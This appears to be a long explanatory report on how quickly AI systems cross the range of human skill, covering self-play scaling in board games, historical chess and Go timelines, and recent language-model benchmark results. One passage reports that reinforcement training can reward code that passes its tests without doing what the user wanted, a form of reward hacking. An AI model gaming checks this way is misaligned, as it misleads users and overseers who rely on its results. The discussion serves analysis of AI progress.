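Self-play can still go wrong. A program might learn tricks that work only against its latest version. Anthony and colleagues think search helps prevent this, because it considers several replies to each move it recommends. A program might also never discover a good move because its network rates the move as hopeless. KataGo therefore mixes random noise into the network's proposals at the start of each search, giving the noise a weight of one quarter. Neither measure is a guarantee, since specially trained opponents later found ways to beat KataGo.

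The loop can stop improving the network well above human level, or below it. In each round, the network can gain at most the difference between its own play and the play of the search that teaches it. At perfect play, that difference is zero. It can also become very small earlier. Wu notes that a search with too few playouts hardly departs from the network's proposals, so the network has little to learn from it. A network too small to absorb what the search finds would also stall.

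### How much strength does more computation buy?

With self-play, human skill no longer limits how good a program can get, but we can't tell from that alone how quickly it will improve. Two sets of experiments measured the rate of improvement by training many programs with different amounts of compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training.

For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks to play Hex on boards from 3-by-3 to 9-by-9. He saved 2,800 versions during training and had them play about 700 million games. A version of MoHex can play perfectly on boards this small, so Jones knew the best possible performance.

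The best results followed the same pattern on every board. With very little compute, the programs played no better than random. Past a certain point, each tenfold increase in compute added about 500 Elo points, until the programs played perfectly. In that range, a program with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two games in three. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven and widened the gap between random and perfect play by 500 points.

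Jones looked for jumps in strength, which might occur if a program suddenly learned some key idea, but found none. If the same is true of larger games, a program's rating should climb through the human range with no sign of when it enters or leaves that range.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, ran a similar experiment on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to line up five pieces on a board with rotating quarters. They express the result as a power law,

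*s* ∝ C^α,

where *s* is playing strength, C is training compute and α is the slope they measured. A player's expected share of the points is its own *s* divided by the sum of both players'. The Elo rating is 400 × log₁₀(*s*), so each tenfold increase in compute adds 400α points. In both games α was 0.55, which gives 220 points per tenfold. Doubling the compute then wins only about 59 percent of games. Jones's Hex data correspond to an α of about 1.3.

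Neumann and Gros don't know why the slopes differ so much. The games may be the reason, or it may be that Jones made his networks deeper as well as wider, while they changed only the width. In their games, too, the line was straight until the programs came close to perfect play, then went flat. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out that a developer can use a line like this to predict how much compute a given level of play will need. But the developer has to measure the slope for that game first.

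The Hex results can be checked only roughly against Go. Jones found that in Hex, ten times more compute in training could replace about fifteen times more compute during play, so a tenfold increase during play is worth about 425 points. AlphaGo's rating rose from about 2,200 on one GPU to 3,144 on 176, or about 420 points for each tenfold increase in GPUs. These figures are too rough to read much into how closely they match, but they suggest that Go isn't wildly different from Hex.

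Perfect play is much further away in Go than on a 9-by-9 Hex board, and no one knows how far above the best humans it is. The flat part of the curve is therefore a poor reason to expect Go programs to stall near human level, though it would be a very good reason in a simpler game where the best humans already play almost perfectly.

### A worked crossing time

Suppose the human range in a game spans 3,000 Elo points. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 500 points, as in Hex, and the compute available to the best program grows tenfold every year, the program gains 500 points a year.

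| Where counting starts | Points to the champion | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3,000 | 6 years |
| Halfway up | 1,500 | 3 years |
| Strong professional | 600 | about 14 months |

Someone who has followed the game from the start sees six years of regular progress, but the same progress looks like a sudden surge to someone who starts paying attention when a program first beats a strong professional. The program passes the champion 14 months after that win and leads the champion by 400 points about ten months later, although it has never improved by more than 500 points a year.

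Now suppose that a large company takes over when the program is 600 points short of the champion and raises compute a hundredfold in a single year. The program gains 1,000 points that year, passing the champion after about seven months and finishing 400 points ahead. On the old trend, that gain would have taken two years. This time progress really is faster, but the speedup comes from the company's budget and has nothing to do with human level. If compute growth then falls back to tenfold a year, progress returns to its old pace.

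In both cases, a short interval between beating a professional and beating a champion is weak evidence of any change in how AI develops. Both applied to Go, because many people began counting at the Fan Hui match and DeepMind had far more hardware than the small teams before it.

The example depends heavily on the slope. At the 220 points per tenfold increase that Neumann and Gros measured, the full climb takes almost 14 years, and the last 600 points take nearly three of them. The year with a hundredfold increase would add only 440 points, leaving the program below the champion.

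It also depends on continued funding. A program at 3,000 points needs about sixteen times the training compute of one at 2,400, so a team with a fixed number of machines would have to train for sixteen times as long. Better methods can replace extra spending, as KataGo's fiftyfold saving did. Without more money or better methods, progress slows sharply past human level, as it would at any other point on the line, rather than continuing "at the same pace or faster", as the usual argument assumes.

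### From board games to mathematics and code

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn by imitation. Their developers train them to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, most of it by people. Starting in 2024, AI companies added a long second stage of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on problems whose answers a computer can check. OpenAI announced its first model of this kind, o1, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the method behind a similar model, R1.

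The basic version works like this:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, say sixteen.
2. A program checks each one. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the code against a set of tests. A correct solution scores 1 and a wrong one 0.
3. Training makes the text of the above-average solutions more probable and the text of the others less probable.
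4. The updated model moves on to more problems.

If four of the sixteen solutions are correct, the average score is 0.25, so each correct solution counts as 0.75 above average and each wrong one as 0.25 below. If only one is correct, it counts as 0.94 above average, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. DeepSeek's method then divides these figures by the spread of the scores.

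DeepSeek applied this training directly to a model that had only learned to predict text. The model's share of correct answers on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for secondary-school students, rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. The checker marked each answer right or wrong, and nobody had to show the model a better solution. In that respect the method resembles the Go loop, though it uses repeated attempts instead of tree search and checked answers instead of won games. Researchers disagree about whether the training gives a model new abilities or mainly makes it more reliable at things it could already sometimes do.

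Several parts of the Go loop are missing, however. Every game of Go has a winner, even when both sides play at random, so AlphaGo Zero could learn from its first game. Random text almost never solves a mathematics problem. Even a model with a 1 percent chance of success on each attempt will fail all sixteen attempts about 85 percent of the time, and when every solution gets the same score, there is nothing to reinforce. Developers therefore start from a model that has already learned a great deal from human writing.

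The problems also don't get harder as the model improves, whereas a Go program playing against itself gets a stronger opponent every time it improves. Once the model solves a problem sixteen times out of sixteen, it learns nothing more from that problem. A person or another program has to come up with harder problems and a reliable way to check the answers.

Search is also weaker for language models than for Go programs. In Go, the rules determine which position follows each move, and a typical position offers about 250 moves. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of possible next pieces of text, and it's hard to tell from half an argument whether the whole will work. DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search and reported that it could not keep improving the model that way. A model can still learn from the best of its own attempts, which are better than its average, but they provide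 a weaker training signal than search did in AlphaGo Zero.

AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in July 2024, comes closest to the original loop. It searches for proofs much as AlphaZero searches for moves, and it learns from the ones that work. It writes the proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Together with a second program for geometry, it solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took days of computing, far longer than contestants get.

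Lean checks every step of a proof, but most automatic checks cover less. A model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and code can pass its tests without doing what the user wanted. Training rewards both just as it rewards good work. Outside mathematics and programming, developers often have no practical automatic check, so training depends on human judgment again, either from people directly or through other models trained to predict what people would approve of.

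## Did other games take months or decades?

Go took decades, which was typical of games. According to AI Impacts (2020), AI took about twenty years or more to cross the range of human performance in chess, draughts and StarCraft, but only three years in image classification, which isn't a game.

| Task | Crossing | Years | Evidence for the start | Evidence for the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957–2006 | 49 | A graph that gives no source | A program's rating passes the highest human rating |
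| Draughts (checkers) | about 1956–1994 | about 38 | A television demonstration | Six draws with the world champion |
| Go | by 1987–2017 | about 30 or more | Informed guesses by Go programmers | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| StarCraft | 1998–2018 | 20 | Private talks with people who write the programs | A win over a strong professional |
| Image classification | 2012–2015 | 3 | The median score of five untrained people | The score of one trained person |

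Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, adds that AI took about two decades to pass human level in backgammon. She thinks progress in poker was similar but gives no dates.

### How good are the dates?

The start dates are the weakest part of the table. For chess, AI Impacts relied on a graph in a 1999 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which puts a program at about 800 Elo in 1957. Another unsourced graph, from a 2002 magazine article, puts a machine above 1,000 Elo in around 1950. AI Impacts chose the later date to avoid exaggerating how long the crossing took. The first complete chess program also dates from 1957, so on these figures programs played like human beginners almost as soon as they could play at all.

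The start date for draughts is based on Arthur Samuel's program, which he showed on American television in February 1956. As evidence of the program's strength, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* cites a story that IBM's share price rose fifteen points when the company demonstrated it to shareholders, but that is weak evidence of how well it played. A footnote includes better evidence from Jonathan Schaeffer, whose team later solved the game. He remarked that Samuel soon had a program that could easily beat novices. In 1962 the program beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as a former Connecticut champion, although he didn't win that title until four years later.

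The end date for draughts is doubtful too. The program Chinook became champion in 1994 because Marion Tinsley, the best player in the game's history, withdrew with pancreatic cancer after six draws. AI Impacts calls its draughts data "somewhat unreliable", but even if programs did not reach beginner level until 1961, they took 33 years to go from beginner to champion.

StarCraft is a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time. People who write StarCraft programs told Korzekwa (2020) that a program able to beat a beginner had probably been possible since 1998. The opponent that comes with the game doesn't count, because it can see things the rules hide from a human player. The crossing ends with a win by DeepMind's AlphaStar over MaNa, a professional who ranked about 13th in that year's championship circuit. This win shows high professional level, some way below the top,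 and the comparison also depends on whether the program may give commands faster than a person can.

A bigger problem with the StarCraft figure is that the 1998 date belongs to the original game, while AlphaStar played StarCraft II, which came out in 2010. For the sequel alone, the crossing could have taken as little as eight years, so StarCraft is poor evidence for either side.

In image classification, a program makes five guesses at what a photograph shows, and one correct guess is enough. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020) bases its untrained level on five people, including staff and friends, who got between 11 and 26 percent wrong, with a median of 19. Its trained level is the 5.1 percent error rate of the better of two people who had learned many of the categories and practised on a few hundred images. The neural network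 AlexNet got 15.3 percent wrong in 2012, and a network by Kaiming He and colleagues got about 4.5 percent wrong in 2015.

Seven people set both ends of the range for the image test, and they were fairly close in skill. Nobody competes at the test as a sport, and it has no world champion. Someone who had studied a few hundred chess positions would still be near the bottom of the chess range, so the three years for images and the 49 for chess measure quite different things.

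### Chess since 1957

Grace estimates that the crossing in chess took about four decades, counting to 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. AI Impacts argues that winning one match doesn't prove Deep Blue was the better player, so it counts to 2006, when Rybka became the first program with a higher rating than any human had reached.

The 2006 rating comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list, which began in 1984. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses the same list but puts the crossing a year earlier, with a program called Shredder. Together with Moravec's figure for 1957, the list shows roughly how fast chess programs improved.

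| Year | Best program | Elo rating | Points gained per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program | about 800 | |
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1,631 | 31 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2,902 | 58 |
| 2020 | Top of the Swedish list | 3,558 | 47 |

Chess programs improved a little faster in the two decades before they passed Kasparov's rating than in the fourteen years after. So progress continued past the top of the human range at roughly the same pace, as the usual argument assumes.

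The argument's conclusion, that AI spends only a short time near human level, fits this case poorly. At the rates in the table, programs spent nearly eight years within 200 rating points of the best human, about half of that time below and half above. A player rated 200 points lower than an opponent can still expect to win about a quarter of the game points between them.

In 2006 the chess program Rybka was rated 51 points above Kasparov's best, enough to expect a score of 57 percent in a match against a player at that level. By 2020 the top program was rated 676 points above Magnus Carlsen's record of 2,882, and a human at Carlsen's peak could expect to score about 2 percent against it. AlphaGo probably gained a lead of about that size over the best Go players within a year or so of beating Lee Sedol. Both leads are uncertain because programs' ratings in chess and Go come mainly from games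 against other programs.

Chess programs are still improving. The free program Stockfish gained up to 46 rating points between versions 17 and 18, and up to 44 more with version 19, so each new version can expect to score up to 56 or 57 percent against the one before. Draughts programs had less room to improve. In 2007 Schaeffer's team proved that either side can force a draw from the starting position, so no program can beat a person who makes no mistakes.

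### Would general AI be as slow?

Grace argued from chess that if AI usually takes a long time to cross the human range in one skill, general AI should take some time to get from the least demanding paid work to AI research. A general system combines many skills, and if each crosses the human range gradually and at a different time, their average won't jump suddenly.

She cautioned that chess, Go, poker and backgammon are similar enough that they could all be exceptions. She also named tasks where AI crossed the range of human ability in years, including arithmetic, narrow perceptual tasks and easy board games.

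Her most interesting doubt is about hardware. Chess programs of the time gained only 30 to 60 Elo points when their hardware doubled. She estimated that a human brain of twice the size would gain about 300:

1. Brain size varies between people with a standard deviation of about 10 percent, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations.
2. The correlation between brain size and intelligence is about one third, so seven standard deviations of size come with about two of intelligence.
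3. A book on chess talent puts the value of that much extra intelligence at about 300 Elo points, a figure Grace calls unjustified.

If the estimate is right, an AI that worked more like a brain could cross the human range much faster than chess programs did. But the calculation extrapolates far beyond the data, because the correlation comes from ordinary differences between people, and nobody has a brain twice the normal size. Jones's Hex programs, which learned by self-play, make the idea a little more plausible. They gained about 150 points for each doubling of training compute, although that was a different game and a different use of hardware.

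Faster hardware explains only part of the progress in chess. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes matches between old and new versions of Stockfish with different amounts of thinking time. Computing power explained 30 to 50 percent of the progress, and better programming explained the rest. The comparison covers only recent versions, so it is weak evidence about the years before Deep Blue.

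### AlphaZero's four hours

AlphaZero is the best-known evidence for a fast crossing of the human range in chess. According to DeepMind's 2017 paper, it started from random moves and played better than Stockfish after four hours of training. In shogi, it passed Elmo, a champion program, in less than two hours. Random play is worse than any beginner's, so AlphaZero crossed the entire human range within four hours in chess and two in shogi.

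AlphaZero's four hours of chess training ran on about 5,000 of Google's chips. A single chip would have needed more than two years to do the same work. As with AlphaGo Zero's short runs in Go, the training began only after the research was done. By then, people had been writing chess programs for sixty years, and the best programs had been stronger than any human for more than ten.

AlphaZero wasn't far ahead of other chess programs. AI Impacts estimates its rating at just under 3,500, based on a small graph with unclear labels. A straight line between the Swedish ratings for 2006 and 2020 gives about 3,420 for 2017. On these figures, AlphaZero was less than two years ahead of the trend, though the two rating scales may not match exactly.

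In a written discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, AI researcher Paul Christiano estimates that the same approach put DeepMind about ten years ahead in Go. The gain was smaller in chess, most likely because programmers had worked much harder on chess than on Go, which left less room for a new method to improve. Yudkowsky offers another explanation, that DeepMind wanted a simple program that could learn several games and wasn't trying for the strongest possible chess.

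Training time matters once a method exists and carries over to a new task, as it did to shogi. If someone invented a board game today, a program could probably go from random play to beating every human player in days, given enough chips.

### Why is the human range so wide?

AI took half a century to go from the level of the worst human chess players to that of the best, which is odd if human brains are as alike as Yudkowsky says. Alexander tried four explanations in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* and was not entirely happy with any of them.

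Grace suggests that people differ because each carries a different load of harmful mutations. Alexander accepts that this could explain why people differ, but he is still puzzled that the gap between a mouse and an average person doesn't dwarf the gap between an average person and Einstein. The suggestion also fits the chess data badly, because a player rated 800 has usually just started, and practice accounts for much of the gap between that player and a master.

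Human brains may be powerful computers that are badly suited to chess. Alexander imagines a girl whose fast gaming computer is locked so that it only runs Minecraft. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it is extremely slow. Similarly, people's brains do a great deal of computation to catch a ball, yet most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. A few prodigies can multiply ten-digit ones. Beginners at chess may use so little of their brain's power that they play almost as badly as anyone could.

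AI Impacts' dates fit this explanation fairly well. Programs reached beginner level in chess and StarCraft almost at once and in draughts within ten years, then took decades to get through the rest of the human range. In image classification, they took more than fourteen years to match an untrained person, then three more to pass a trained one. We would expect this pattern if evolution had made people good at seeing but not at chess. Alexander himself rejected the explanation because self-driving cars had stalled between the worst and the best human drivers, even though brains are built for moving through the world, but one case on each side is weak evidence.

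A system may be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, and still perform within the human range overall. Long after Deep Blue's win, people could still exploit chess programs' weaknesses, and a person working with a program could beat either one alone. One of Alexander's commenters noted that as late as 2017 the best programs misjudged certain blocked endgames that people could solve. This mixture helps explain why the last stretch took so long, but not the slow progress before it, because programs in 1970 were simply bad at chess.

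Alexander was surprised that such averages fall within the human range so often. Another commenter had a good explanation, which is that people only arrange contests between humans and computers when both have a chance. The same selection could distort the whole table of crossing times, because a game that computers mastered in two years would never have become a famous test of AI. Grace's quick cases, such as arithmetic, are the kind of task that gets left out.

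The range of human ability may really be vast, because humans are so far beyond other animals that there is plenty of room between the worst of them and the best. Alexander cites a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a spread not much smaller than the gap of 550 or more between the smallest of them and a chimpanzee. He compares this with whales. Two subspecies of blue whale differ in size by more than a bacterium and an elephant do, because once evolution finds a way to make an animal bigger, it can keep doing so.

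Alexander thought this explained the data best. The good news, in his view, was that steady progress would take a long time to cross such a wide range in planning or politics, as it did in chess. The bad news was that if evolution produced such large differences so quickly, intelligence must be easy to increase once the basic design works. He compared this to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but then easy to enlarge by adding hydrogen. He admitted that AI in 2017 didn't look like this, since each improvement in chess programs took a lot of work.

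Brain volume is a crude measure of intelligence, as Alexander says. The chess record also can't show whether people's innate abilities differ this much, because players at the two ends of the Elo scale have practiced such different amounts.

### If everyone practised

In Go, AI took decades to get from the level of people who hardly play to the level of people who have trained all their lives. A comment under the forum post *inference cost limits the impact of ever larger models* considers how wide the human range would be if everybody trained seriously. The commenter guesses that a median person could then reach a few dan as an amateur, and that an unusually weak player would be only about ten stones below the best in the world. (A stone is roughly the gap in strength that one handicap stone makes up for.) The commenter also guesses that doubling the size of a network like AlphaZero's is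 worth about one stone, so a network about a thousand times larger would cover the whole range.

These are rough guesses, but they can be converted to years using the historical pace of Go programs. Christiano puts that pace at about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, so ten stones would have taken a decade. The figure for chess is similar. An AI Impacts footnote puts professional level at about 2,200. Programs gained 58 points a year between 1984 and 2006, and at that pace they needed about twelve years to get from professional level to Carlsen's record. Counting only trained players cuts the crossing from several decades to about one, which is still much longer than months.

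The rest of the speed in Go came from an increase in research effort. The commenter calls the final surge "mostly an artifact" of how suddenly that effort increased, and thinks a similar increase could take a program from average to best within a year. Christiano likewise says rapid progress was possible in Go because so few people had invested in it before.

Christiano estimated how far DeepMind got ahead of a trend of 200 Elo points a year. AlphaZero was about 3,200 points stronger than the best program of 2012, which amounts to sixteen years of progress in five and puts it eleven years ahead of the trend. He subtracted at least two years for extra hardware and some more for the inflated ratings that self-play produces, which left seven to nine years, but then chose ten as his best guess.

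Christiano's first estimate, calculated in stones, was lower, at about five or six years. Yudkowsky objected that stones might make the jump look small, and that somebody could have picked them with hindsight to make the history look smooth. Christiano answered that he was using "stone" to mean a fixed amount of Elo, and that the graph behind his trend was older than AlphaGo. But his estimate rose when he recalculated it in Elo, so Yudkowsky was right to be suspicious of the first one.

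Deep Blue may be another example. It was a special-purpose machine backed by a large company, and it beat Kasparov eight or nine years before programs on ordinary computers passed the best human rating. Its lead is much less certain than AlphaGo's, though, because the evidence for it is a single six-game match. In both cases the company also brought new ideas, so we can't tell how much of the gain money alone would have produced.

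The commenter expects no such surge for general AI, because investment will already be very high by the time a system approaches the level of the average person, and nobody will be able to multiply it again so quickly. This is a sensible reason to expect general AI to cross the human range more slowly than Go programs crossed the last part of it. But the argument depends on investment having levelled off by then, and it doesn't cover the possibility of a better method that needs no extra money.

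### Months for some tasks, decades for others

Chess, draughts and Go each took decades, and the doubts about their start dates are too small to change that. Backgammon took about two decades, according to Grace. The evidence for "months" comes from the last stage of progress in Go, from beating a professional to beating the champion, and from AlphaZero, if one counts only its training time. In image classification, AI took years to move between two fairly close levels of skill.

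In the games that took decades, programs started at beginner level, and small groups improved them while computers slowly got faster. Go programs were already better than nearly all amateurs when a rich company began working on Go, so they soon passed the best players. A forecaster looking at a new task should therefore ask how good the best system already is, how much more money and effort somebody could suddenly put into it, and whether a proven method is ready to use, as one was for AlphaZero.

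## How fast do general-purpose models pass human scores on tests?

General-purpose language models have passed human scores on several hard tests within about a year, while chess and Go programs took decades to get through the human range. But most of the tests can't measure how far a model exceeds people, and testing conditions account for some of the speed.

The score a model has to pass is the test's human baseline, the measured result of some group of people.

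| Test | Human baseline | A score below it | A score at or above it | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions) | 65%, PhD-level experts | 39%, late 2023 | 77.3%, September 2024 | about 10 months |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold-medal line: 29 of 42 points in 2024, 35 in 2025 | 28 points, July 2024 | 35 points, July 2025 | 12 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 60%, average test-taker | 3.0%, May 2025 | 84.6%, February 2026 | 9 months |
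| ARC-AGI-3 (small games) | 100%, because people can solve every game | 0.5%, March 2026 | None on the comparable measure, which stood at 62.7% in September 2026 | No crossing in the first 6 months |

### Science questions

Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote GPQA's 448 multiple-choice questions so that a web search wouldn't reveal the answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from other fields got only 34 percent right, even after spending more than half an hour per question with full web access. Guessing would give 25 percent. Experts who had or were pursuing a PhD in the field scored 65 percent, or 74 percent excluding mistakes they later recognised. GPT-4 had already passed the non-experts, with 39 percent.

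OpenAI's o1 scored higher than the human experts on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports 77.3 percent for o1 and 50.6 percent for the company's earlier model GPT-4o.

The 65 percent baseline doesn't apply to Diamond, because a question got into that subset only if both experts who checked it answered correctly and most of the outsiders didn't. Those experts would therefore score 100 percent. OpenAI recruited a new group of people with PhDs and reported that o1 was the first model to beat them, but added that this didn't make o1 more capable than someone with a PhD in all respects. Physics also raised o1's average a lot, with a score of 92.8 percent, compared with 69.2 in biology and 64.7 in chemistry.

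*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts earlier, noting that the best models of early 2023 did little better than guess. Consistent with this, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored 31 percent in a later run by Vals AI, a company that tests models. Models therefore went from scoring little better than chance to beating PhD-level experts on this test in about a year and a half. Go programs took at least 28 years to get from beginner to professional level. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because answering multiple-choice questions is a much smaller part of a chemist's work than playing Go is of a Go professional's.

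### The Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets school students six problems worth seven points each, and about one contestant in twelve wins gold. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof and a companion geometry program scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. In 2025 DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35, the minimum for gold that year. Relative to the gold cutoff, which depends on how contestants score, DeepMind's result improved by only one point in a year.

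The conditions changed far more than the ranking did. Deep Think read the problems in ordinary English, without translation into Lean, and finished within the contestants' time limit instead of taking days. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the best-supported crossings of human level, because the problems were new and the organisers certified the result.

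GPT-4o is a better starting point for general-purpose models than AlphaProof, which was built for mathematics. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and solved an average of 1.8 of the 15 problems on that year's AIME, an earlier and easier round in the selection of the American team. General-purpose models therefore went from failing a national qualifier to scoring at gold-medal level on the Olympiad in about fourteen months, though some contestants still scored higher than Deep Think in 2025.

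### Puzzles and small games

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, produces the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system copes with unfamiliar problems. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule behind it, and applies that rule to a new grid. People took a median of 2.2 minutes per attempt and succeeded in 62 percent of 13,405 recorded attempts. Frontier models scored below 5 percent when the test came out in 2025.

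Margondai and colleagues list ARC-AGI-2 among the more durable human advantages, citing results up to the end of 2025. By the time their paper appeared in July 2026, the best score had been well above the human average for five months. Even in careful papers, lists of things AI can't do go out of date quickly. But a model can beat the average test-taker without matching the best. Nearly every puzzle was solved by at least one person, so a model that scores 84.6 percent still misses some puzzles that people solved.

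ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small interactive games without instructions. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, the best model scored 0.5 percent around the test's release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent on 3 September.

On the same day GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9 percent, using a different harness, the software that shows the model the game and passes its moves back. The foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, gave 62.7 percent. The higher score came from a harness with features that OpenAI designed to help its model keep track of long sessions. The 62.7 percent score is the right one for comparing models over time, and by that measure they have approached the human score very fast but have not passed it. Someone asking whether AI can now play these games as well as people might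 reasonably prefer the 99.9 percent score, provided the extra software comes with the product.

Test conditions had made a similarly large difference in 2024, when OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. Under the same limits as human contestants, ten hours in total and 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points and finished in the middle of the field. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal line.

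### How far to trust the intervals

Margondai and colleagues conclude that models have repeatedly gone from well below an expert baseline to matching or beating it in one to two years. They limit this conclusion to tasks that are short, clearly specified and easy to mark, and they discount many of the reported scores.

One problem is contamination, which means that a model saw the test or its answers during training. SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project and runs the project's own tests on the model's repair. Researchers found that models could often name the file containing the bug from the report alone, far more often for SWE-bench's projects than for others. If the models were just good at finding bugs, they should do about equally well on both. By some estimates, leaked solutions and weak tests inflated success rates several times over.

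Faulty questions are another problem. About 6.5 percent of the questions in MMLU, a widely used general exam, have a wrong answer in the key. SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of the bug test, has a larger share of faulty problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that reject correct repairs. A model that fixed every bug could therefore still fail about a sixth of the benchmark, unless it happened to write, or remember, the one version the tests accept.

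Developers also test their own models. In one study by people affiliated with Microsoft, a system that coordinates several models correctly diagnosed 80 to 85.5 percent of 304 difficult published cases, while 21 doctors averaged 20 percent. The doctors were generalists working on cases picked for being extreme, and they weren't allowed to search or consult a colleague, so the comparison is weak evidence of who is better at diagnosis in a hospital. Results were more modest on OpenAI's GDPval, a set of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals marked the work without knowing who had done it, and judged the best 2025 model at least as good as the human expert in just under half of the tasks. Performance had roughly tripled since the 2024 models.

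The three discounts affect the four tests in the table unequally, and none weakens the Olympiad result much. The claim that a model passed the experts on GPQA rests on a test that OpenAI ran itself, with experts it chose, ten months after the questions became public. Others have since repeated the measurement, including Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and compares developers' published GPQA Diamond scores with those from its own runs. Independent runs can't rule out contamination, but they make it hard to believe that models still score below the experts.

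The one-to-two-year figure also covers only tests on which models have already passed human scores. It leaves out tasks on which models still score below people, however long they have done so. The tests are also young. GPQA was less than three years old when Margondai and colleagues published, so nobody could have observed a five-year crossing on it. The figure is a fair summary of the tests that models have beaten, but it would be too optimistic as a forecast for a test picked at random.

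### Why the scores stop

A test is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer separate them or show further improvement.

Measuring chess programs only by their results against the best human would hide large improvements. The top program of 2020 could expect to score 98 percent against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and one rated 400 Elo points higher would score 99.8 percent. Elo ratings avoid this problem because programs also play each other, but a test with a fixed list of questions doesn't get harder as models improve.

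The top models' scores on GPQA Diamond are now too close to rank them reliably. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, an independent comparison, puts GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3 percent. The same model scores 96.1 percent at its "Max" setting, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's lighter line of models, scores 95.3 percent. Astra's best score is two questions ahead of Flash's, which is less than the margin of error on a 198-question test. Vals AI has moved the test to its archive.

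Errors in the answer key lower the ceiling further. Astra's answers differ from the key on about seven questions, and we can't tell from the score alone which of the two is wrong. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, notes that tests often saturate below 100 percent for this reason, especially when they include Olympiad-level mathematics.

Harder questions only delay the point at which models can answer nearly all of a test. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of advanced mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of it. In June 2026 Epoch AI issued a corrected version after finding errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. According to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the corrected version that September,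 fourteen months after Tier 4 came out, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

A test with a maximum score can still show a clear lead over people if they find it hard enough. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report it published with that model in 2026, includes a virology exam on which experts averaged 22 percent and the model scored 59 percent. GPQA leaves much less room above the human score, because experts got two-thirds of its questions right.

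### A task without a ceiling near human level

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same task, which is to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

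In eleven months, the models went from slightly below this human result to thirteen times it. Measured in doublings of speed, they started 0.4 below the human and ended 3.7 above. If they doubled at a steady rate, they passed the human within about five weeks.

The same results look quite different as percentages of running time removed. If the original code takes an hour to run, the human's version takes 15 minutes and Mythos Preview's about 69 seconds. Claude Opus 4 removed 67 percent of the running time, the human 75 percent and Mythos Preview 98 percent. Reported that way, the task would look much like GPQA, with a model a little below people one year and close to the maximum the next. This would hide Mythos Preview's 13-fold lead over the human, which is visible on an open-ended scale (one with no maximum at or near human performance).

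Anthropic warns against reading much into the 52-fold figure. The possible speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and the result doesn't mean that real training runs go 52 times faster. Comparing models with each other and with a person on the same task is more informative. But the human baseline is weak, because four to eight hours is only one working day, and someone with a month would presumably get well past a 4-fold speed-up. Anthropic also designed the task, ran it and supplied the human estimate.

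The Opus 5 system card reports that Anthropic had seen no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress that it could attribute to AI. A company's model can outperform its researchers many times over at one step of the work while the company still moves less than twice as fast overall, because the other steps take as long as before.

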